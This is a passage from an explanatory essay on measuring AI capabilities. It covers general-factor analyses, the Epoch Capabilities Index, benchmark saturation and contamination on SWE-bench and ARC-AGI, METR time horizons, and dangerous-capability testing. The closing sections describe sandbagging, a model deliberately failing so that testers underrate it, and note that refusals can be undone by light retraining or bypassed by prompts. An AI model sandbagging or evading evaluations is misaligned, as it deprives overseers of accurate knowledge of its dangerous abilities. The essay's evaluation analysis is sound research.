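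Krakauer also removed the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five tests have almost equal weights in it, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one test then has to be below zero on others, and the average correlation will be near −0.25 even if no skill comes at the expense of any other. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, though 19 models are few to draw conclusions from.

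### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single general score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It lets people compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, although only about a fifth of the possible scores were available. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

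score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. This gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 a capability of 1.60. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts 93 per cent for GPT-5 and 17 per cent for GPT-4. Unlike a 2024 method by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, this one doesn't rely on any assumption about how performance depends on the computing power used in training.

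Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. The index therefore assumes a general capability, and any evidence for one has to come from how well the formula fits. It fits fairly well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index also correlates with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need for them. It accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. However, newer models tend to score higher on both measures, so the two would agree to some extent anyway.

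The index ranks models better than it measures the distance between them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same increase in temperature. The S-curve in Ho and colleagues' formula determines the spacing between models, and a different curve could stretch part of the scale while leaving their order almost unchanged. This is a problem for arguments that use the index to show that progress is speeding up, as some arguments about takeoff do.

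The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and has separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering.

### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. The correlation is nearly as high when the two benchmarks cover different subjects as when they cover the same one. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks that include models from many years tend to agree more, because models released far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

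In 2025 Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, reported in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounts for about half the variance, much less than in Krakauer's five-benchmark table. The analysis covered many more benchmarks, including computer use, video and games, and it filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar cases. A second component was only borderline significant. It separates models good at long tasks with tools from those good at vision and advanced maths, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

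The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better at software engineering than expected from their general score. They do worse than expected at maths, but the gap is less than a point for two recent versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Both would produce almost the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and suggests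 that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. That spending shows that developers expect the data to help, but the data may also help with other tasks.

### Thomson's model

Godfrey Thomson had a different explanation for Spearman's correlations. Suppose that there are N independent abilities, where N is large, and that each test draws at random on half of them. A test score is the sum of the abilities it draws on. If each ability adds one unit of variance, a score has a variance of N/2. Two tests have about N/4 abilities in common, and only these can make their scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is N/4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

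(N/4) / (N/2) = 0.5

In twelve tests of this kind, the first component would account for about 54 per cent of the variance, even though the abilities are unrelated and only about one in 4,096 of them affects every test. For the average correlation to reach the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to draw on 73 per cent of the abilities.

More generally, if one test draws on a share p of the abilities and another on a share q, their scores correlate at √(p × q). A single general ability that correlates at √p with the first test and √q with the second would produce the same correlation between them. We therefore can't determine which account is right by studying the correlations more closely, however many models we test.

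If Thomson is right, the first component still roughly measures the total of a model's abilities, but improving one ability would leave the others unchanged. This matters to a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make weapons and keep its other skills. If the skills are separate, the developer may be able to do this with modest losses, but if they all depend on one general ability, the developer can hardly weaken that ability without weakening all the skills.

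### How to tell the explanations apart

Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether a model has one general ability or many, but experiments could help. Researchers could train a model further on a single skill, such as chess, and test it on other skills. If the training raised a general ability, all scores should improve. On Thomson's account, scores should improve only on tests that draw on some of the same abilities as chess. If the skills are wholly separate, no other scores should improve. That last result would be hard to interpret, though, because the training might have taught the model about chess without affecting any general ability it has.

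Model size is another possible common cause. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's general factor score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, so a linear fit would account for about 29 per cent of the variance in those scores. But size is not itself an ability, and a larger model may simply be better at each of many separate skills. If the correlations between benchmark scores almost disappeared among models of equal size and training budget, scale would explain most of the general factor.

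Overlapping training data could have a similar effect, since most large models learn from much the same internet text. To test this, researchers could train models of equal size on different collections of text. If the models' rankings then varied from subject to subject depending on their training text, shared data would be a better explanation than a general ability.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model was trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. New benchmarks also tend to get attention because leading models do badly on them, so the well-known ones aren't a fair sample. The studies described above are observations of finished models, so they are a poor substitute for such experiments.

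The tables' columns are mostly different subjects, and almost never the same subject with and without a tool. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write, and concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and its tools together. We can't tell whether this is right from tests without tools, because the same models might rank differently with them.

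### Predicting success from what a question demands

A model's factor score can change when researchers add other models to the table, which is awkward if the score is supposed to describe something inside the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from what each question demands. It introduces 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

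A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided that no other demand is higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues note that repeating the hardest of these questions 500 times each would lower its average to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. They call the average a measure of performance, which depends on both the model and the set of questions, and treat ability as a property of the model.

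For each of 15 models, they also trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 per cent of the time. This figure fell to 81 per cent for types of task absent from the program's training data and 75 per cent for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

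This is better evidence of abilities that carry over to new tasks than any share of variance is, because the predictions were about results outside the data used to make them. It is not evidence for 18 separate abilities, since a version with only six of the scales did about as well. The abilities also depend on the test conditions. Repeating the hard questions doesn't change them, but a different prompt or a calculator might. All the questions were in text, and few resembled the long tasks with tools that people now give to AI agents.

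### Strength, football and strange intelligence

One defence of the word "intelligence" is an analogy with physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, so "strong" is a useful description even though no single muscle does all of a strong person's lifting. By the same reasoning, we can call one model more intelligent than another without assuming that intelligence is a single thing inside the model.

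One reply to this uses the example of a football quotient, an average of scores for skills such as dribbling, shooting and tackling. It would rank players fairly well, because they have similar bodies, but it would work less well for goalkeepers. A language model could get top marks in a written exam on the rules and be unable to play in a match. According to this reply, test scores correlate in people because human brains are built to much the same plan, and AI systems need not be. Defenders of a single general ability can answer that most leading models now have similar designs, and that the computing power and data used in training may play the part that shared biology plays in people. Both sides have a point, because comparing general ability works well for successive language models and poorly for a language model and a driverless car.

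Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and argue that any single scale of general intelligence must be arbitrary. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think nobody has a principled way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments. For any formula that gives a system one score, an about equally plausible formula will give a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill at some things with mistakes that few people would make. A bizarre error therefore doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't show that people are, and a high IQ test score doesn't show that a system is broadly capable.

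They are right about the weights, as Legg and Hutter's measure illustrates. But how much the weights matter depends on how strongly the scores correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the average of any six will correlate at 0.94 with the average of the other six. For a wide range of language models, then, many different choices of weights will give nearly the same ranking. But they may well rank two leading models released in the same month in different orders, because those models' scores are close together.

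The benchmark rankings would differ even more if the table included people. Most people find certain visual puzzles easy and can do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single number can reproduce both orderings, so whether such a model counts as "above human level" overall depends on how many puzzles the index includes. But an uneven profile doesn't guarantee that people will keep an advantage somewhere, because a system can be far better than people at some things and only slightly better at everything else.

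Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 assessing AI systems by a profile of ten abilities. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities that Ilić and Gignac also used, and set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A profile shows weaknesses that an average would hide, and it needs no weights until someone adds up the ten scores. However, human categories may not be natural ones for machines. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of them in language models and did not find them as separate factors. A low score in one category can still matter in practice. A model that can't remember last week's conversation will be a poor lawyer in a case that lasts a year, even if its average across the other nine abilities is excellent.

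## What saturated benchmarks show about ability outside the test

We learn little about how good a model is from a score near the maximum, whether it is the model's only score or one in a profile of ten. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the top that their results no longer distinguish them. Some benchmarks now become saturated within months of release. A model with a near-perfect score may be very good at the kind of work the test samples, or it may only be very good at the test itself.

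### Why scores bunch together at the top

Examiners often use item-response theory, which gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to the chance of success. With every slope set to 1, one more unit of ability raises that chance from 50 to 73 per cent when ability equals difficulty, but only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent when ability is already four units above difficulty.

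On a test of 100 equally hard questions, the same improvement therefore adds 23 correct answers in the middle of the range and about one at the top, where luck can easily change a score by one answer. For the expected gap between two such models to be twice its standard error, a tester needs about 33 questions in the middle of the range and about 760 at the top. Adding harder questions usually takes less work than adding hundreds of the same difficulty.

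Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse. If the key is wrong on three of 100 questions, a candidate who knows the subject perfectly scores 97, and one who scores 100 has probably seen the key.

A small gain near the top of a benchmark can thus hide a large gain in ability, but the reverse can also happen. Gregory Lewis points out that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less.

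### Outgrown or fitted

A model whose ability is far above the difficulty of a test's hardest questions should do well on other questions of the same difficulty, while a model that training has fitted to the test should do worse on them. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it assumes that a candidate has the same ability on every question.

A model can be fitted to a benchmark to different degrees. It may have memorised the answers because they were in its training data, an overlap researchers call contamination. Or it may have been trained on thousands of similar problems. New questions of the same type would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but a model trained on similar problems would still do well until the type of question changed.

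In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested models on about 1,200 new word problems. They wrote the problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But the scores of the strongest models of the time dropped very little, so memorised answers can't explain most of their success on GSM8K.

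In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered the old problems instead. They made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and changed the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores a little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five small ones from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and by about 17 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview. The remark may make the problem harder for people too, so not all of the loss is evidence of fitting. All of these models are now well out of date, but the same methods work on new ones.

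### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test.

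OpenAI had experienced engineers review the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description left out, in one case a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked for repairs to faults that the description didn't mention.

These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models' 80.9 per cent would be about 3 points below the ceiling rather than 19.

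Some models did have information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new code and the line numbers where it belonged.

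This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. A model that has memorized one repair word for word may still be able to work out most of the others.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most about 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of them. Flaws in a benchmark can make a model look better as well as worse, because some hidden tests check too little and let an incomplete repair pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4 per cent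 of the tasks.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to resist this kind of fitting. The original test, which he published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The candidate has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls core knowledge, which children typically acquire before the age of four. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

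The best AI systems have now saturated all three. These are some of the scores as of late November 2026 from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

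On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, three of these models tie and the fourth is two points behind, but on ARC-AGI-3 their scores range from almost zero to perfect. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores close to the top on ARC-AGI-1 but can hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Its skill with the grids doesn't carry over to finding out how an unfamiliar game works.

Some evidence also suggests that models fit to a test's format. In 2025 ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids in which numbers stood for colours, without mentioning colours or ARC. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched each number to the colour ARC uses for it. The model had evidently learned from a lot of ARC material, though it still had to find the rule for each new puzzle.

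Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent two weeks later, and GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent at the start of September. The public can't see the games used for these scores, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the results. However, developers could have trained their models on many similar games.

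Part of the rise comes from the models' surroundings. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what it can keep from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent in OpenAI's. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. The leaderboard figures above may not all come from the same harness, which could account for some of the differences between models.

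Harnesses built by outsiders can matter as much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, an agent that can have a program written and tested to model each game's rules, then use that program to plan. Tycho scored 100 per cent in July 2026, though on the public games, which its makers could study in advance.

In OpenAI's harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, because an AI might need far more trial and error to solve a game. The result is good evidence that Astra learns new games quickly, and it is hard to explain by memory alone. ARC Prize doesn't consider it proof of general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

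### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against memorised answers comes from problems that had no known answer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Since no proof existed before then, Claude's training data could not have contained one.

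Part of the credit belongs to Alpöge, who guided the approach. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found, without such guidance, the core of a new method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Many results in computer science relied on the assumption that every method for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A model that only repeated what it had read would have repeated this assumption, but the new method disproved it.

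These proofs show what AI systems can do at their best, but not how often they succeed, because companies rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable environment, since a computer can check a formal proof exactly. A model that is right once in fifty attempts can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof, whereas someone picking one of its attempts at random would have only a 2 per cent chance of getting a correct one.

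Exact checking also helps in training, because developers can automatically reward every correct answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this kind of training has driven progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of ability on other problems with exact checks, but weaker evidence of ability to run a company or advise a patient.

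### Measuring tasks in human hours

Benchmarks are often named for a broader ability than their questions measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, and many were meant to measure something whose definition is disputed, such as reasoning. The kiwi problem, for example, is nominally about arithmetic, but a model that can add well may fail it by misjudging which facts matter.

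METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a quantity that is easier to interpret, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks on which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The curve is close to the item-response formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

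A time horizon in hours has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it are limited in length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours. The model failed so few tasks that METR could hardly tell where its limit was. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting one mistake reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

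*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on longer and more open-ended tasks in November and concluded that progress was fast but increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

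The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

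Human time is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed about half the time. Among tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore can't tell whether a model can do a particular two-hour job from the job's length alone.

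### Programmers in their own code

METR compared tests with work most directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks took 19 per cent longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

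The same models performed impressively on METR's tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the first time-horizon paper, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 50 minutes, up from two seconds for GPT-2. The two results are compatible because the test and the workplace differed in several ways. The people who set METR's time estimates were new to the code, whereas the programmers in the trial knew their projects thoroughly and had less to gain from help. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while much of what an AI would have needed in the trial was in the programmers' heads. A computer scores METR's tasks, but a real project also needs readable code and documentation that its maintainers will accept.

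The grading method alone can make a large difference to a score. In another METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38 per cent of 18 real programming tasks, but none of the repairs the researchers examined was ready to use without further work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that no model in the original time-horizon paper succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks.

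METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR did not trust these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true saving was likely larger.

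A different design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study shows that a better model can help people much more, at least on this task. But it has no group working without AI, and it uses a fixed exercise instead of the participants' own work.

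Recent comparisons still find a gap between benchmark results and real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from that index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't measure how much a model's performance drops outside the test, because the extrapolations and the companies' figures concern different tasks. Measuring that would require giving the same model the same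 job twice, once with full instructions and an automatic marker, and once in an office where it has to ask colleagues what they want.

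## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Testers give the model a task, some tools and a set amount of computing power, see whether it succeeds, and conclude what it can or cannot do. Underestimating the model is the more serious mistake in these tests, because the developer may then release it with fewer safeguards.

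### What a failure shows

Success is fairly easy to interpret. If a model breaks into a test server, it can do so with that prompt, those tools and that budget, unless it was lucky or had seen the answer. A failure shows only that this combination wasn't enough. To say that the model cannot do the task at all, a tester needs to know its ceiling, which is its best performance in any permitted environment:

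ceiling(model) = max V(model, e), over all permitted environments e

The environment here includes the prompt, the tools and the budget. Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and more computing time. Testers can't try every combination, because the number of possible prompts is in practice unlimited. Even twenty prompts, ten sets of tools and five budgets make 1,000 settings, and trying each one 128 times would take 128,000 runs for a single task.

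A wide search also produces flukes. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each try, and a tester gives it ten tries in each of 1,000 settings. The model will succeed at least four times in about 13 of the settings, so a tester who reports the best result will put its success rate at 40 per cent or more. Repeating the winning setting with fresh tries removes this error, but there is no equally simple way to correct the opposite error of missing the setting in which the model would have done well.

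Testers can make a failure more informative by giving the model more help than any real user would have, such as training on similar tasks or some of the intermediate results. If it still fails, it will probably fail with less help too. This assumes that extra help never makes the model perform worse and that the testers have thought of the kinds of help an attacker would use.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state such assumptions openly and defend them. These include, among others, that elicitation is adequate, that the account of possible threats is complete, and that test tasks are good proxies for the real ones. They argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. That seems right at least for elicitation, since the evidence that it was adequate is mostly that the testers tried hard.

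### When a model "tries"

A model may also fail a test because it wasn't attempting the task. Many models refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is little evidence about whether the model could have complied. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin proposed that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

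They say a model is "trying" to do X when doing X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model has intentions. Their test is that the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34". If the user instead tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer. But it would also answer 57 for 24 and 34, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

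Under Harding and Sharadin's approach, testers would discard every output on which the model wasn't trying and calculate the success rate from the rest. The model would count as having the ability if that rate were high enough under at least one set of background conditions. These invented figures show a model's results on 100 requests in each of three settings.

| Setting | Tries | Successes | Success rate, all requests | Success rate when it tries |
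|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10 | 8 | 8% | 80% |
| Request with solved examples | 60 | 48 | 48% | 80% |
| Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning | 60 | 57 | 57% | 95% |

According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples mainly get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it attempts that task. Taken alone, the first row's 8 per cent would make the model look nearly harmless. However, the same row's 80 per cent comes from only ten attempts, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a whole field from a narrow range of attempts.

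They identify the model with its parameters and architecture. The background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, the filters on inputs and outputs, and even the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If testers hold a piece of software fixed in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. A complicated enough arrangement of software around a model may also amount to a new model.

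Under this definition, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write malicious code but has no ability to deliver it in that deployment. A thief who copies the parameters gets the model without the filter. Training a model to refuse similarly makes it try less often without making it less skilled, and a little further training often undoes the refusals. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as strictly a new one, but count its success after a little retraining as evidence that the original had the ability. They suggest that the computing needed for the retraining could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

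Perfect refusal training would complicate their view. If no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the model can't produce any, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest that to have a capability, a model might need an available course of action that would lead to success, and a perfect refuser has none. This hardly matters for today's models, because people keep finding prompts that get around the training.

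Deliberate failure is harder to deal with. Suppose a model adds correctly and then reports one more than the total. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the wording changes, so it passes the test for trying to add. But every answer is wrong, so the tester concludes that it can't add. A constant error of one would be easy to notice, but a more varied one might not be. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers can't always tell from behaviour alone what best explains an output, and may have to examine the model's internal workings. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names this problem, which researchers call sandbagging, as one for which the company is still developing tests.

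### Cold storage, the web and a calculator

Harding and Sharadin's definition describes what a model could do in good conditions. A company deciding what to connect a model to also needs to know what it can do now and what it could bring about in the future. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, use separate terms for these in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*.

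Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose files sit in cold storage still has the absolute capability to converse. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do now with the affordances it has, so a system without internet access lacks the contextual capability to browse the web. Reachable capabilities include contextual capabilities and anything the system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can reach six-digit addition by finding an online calculator.

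Giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. By contrast, during training on a fixed collection of text, a system's absolute capabilities may grow enormously while all it can do in its present context is predict the next piece of text.

Absolute capability is close to what people mean by intrinsic capability, but its definition is too broad. "Any hypothetical set" of affordances could include a far stronger model, which would have the same role as the big brother in Lewis's example, and Sharkey and colleagues set no limit on such help.

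Unlike Harding and Sharadin, Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts and any database from which the model retrieves text as part of the "AI system". Suppose a developer puts the manual for a hacking program into a model's standing prompt, and the model can then use the program. Sharkey and colleagues would say the developer has made a system with a new capability, which may need a new audit. Harding and Sharadin would say the model could do this all along and the prompt only brought it out. Both descriptions fit the facts, but an auditor who relied on the second might see no reason to repeat the audit after the prompt changed.

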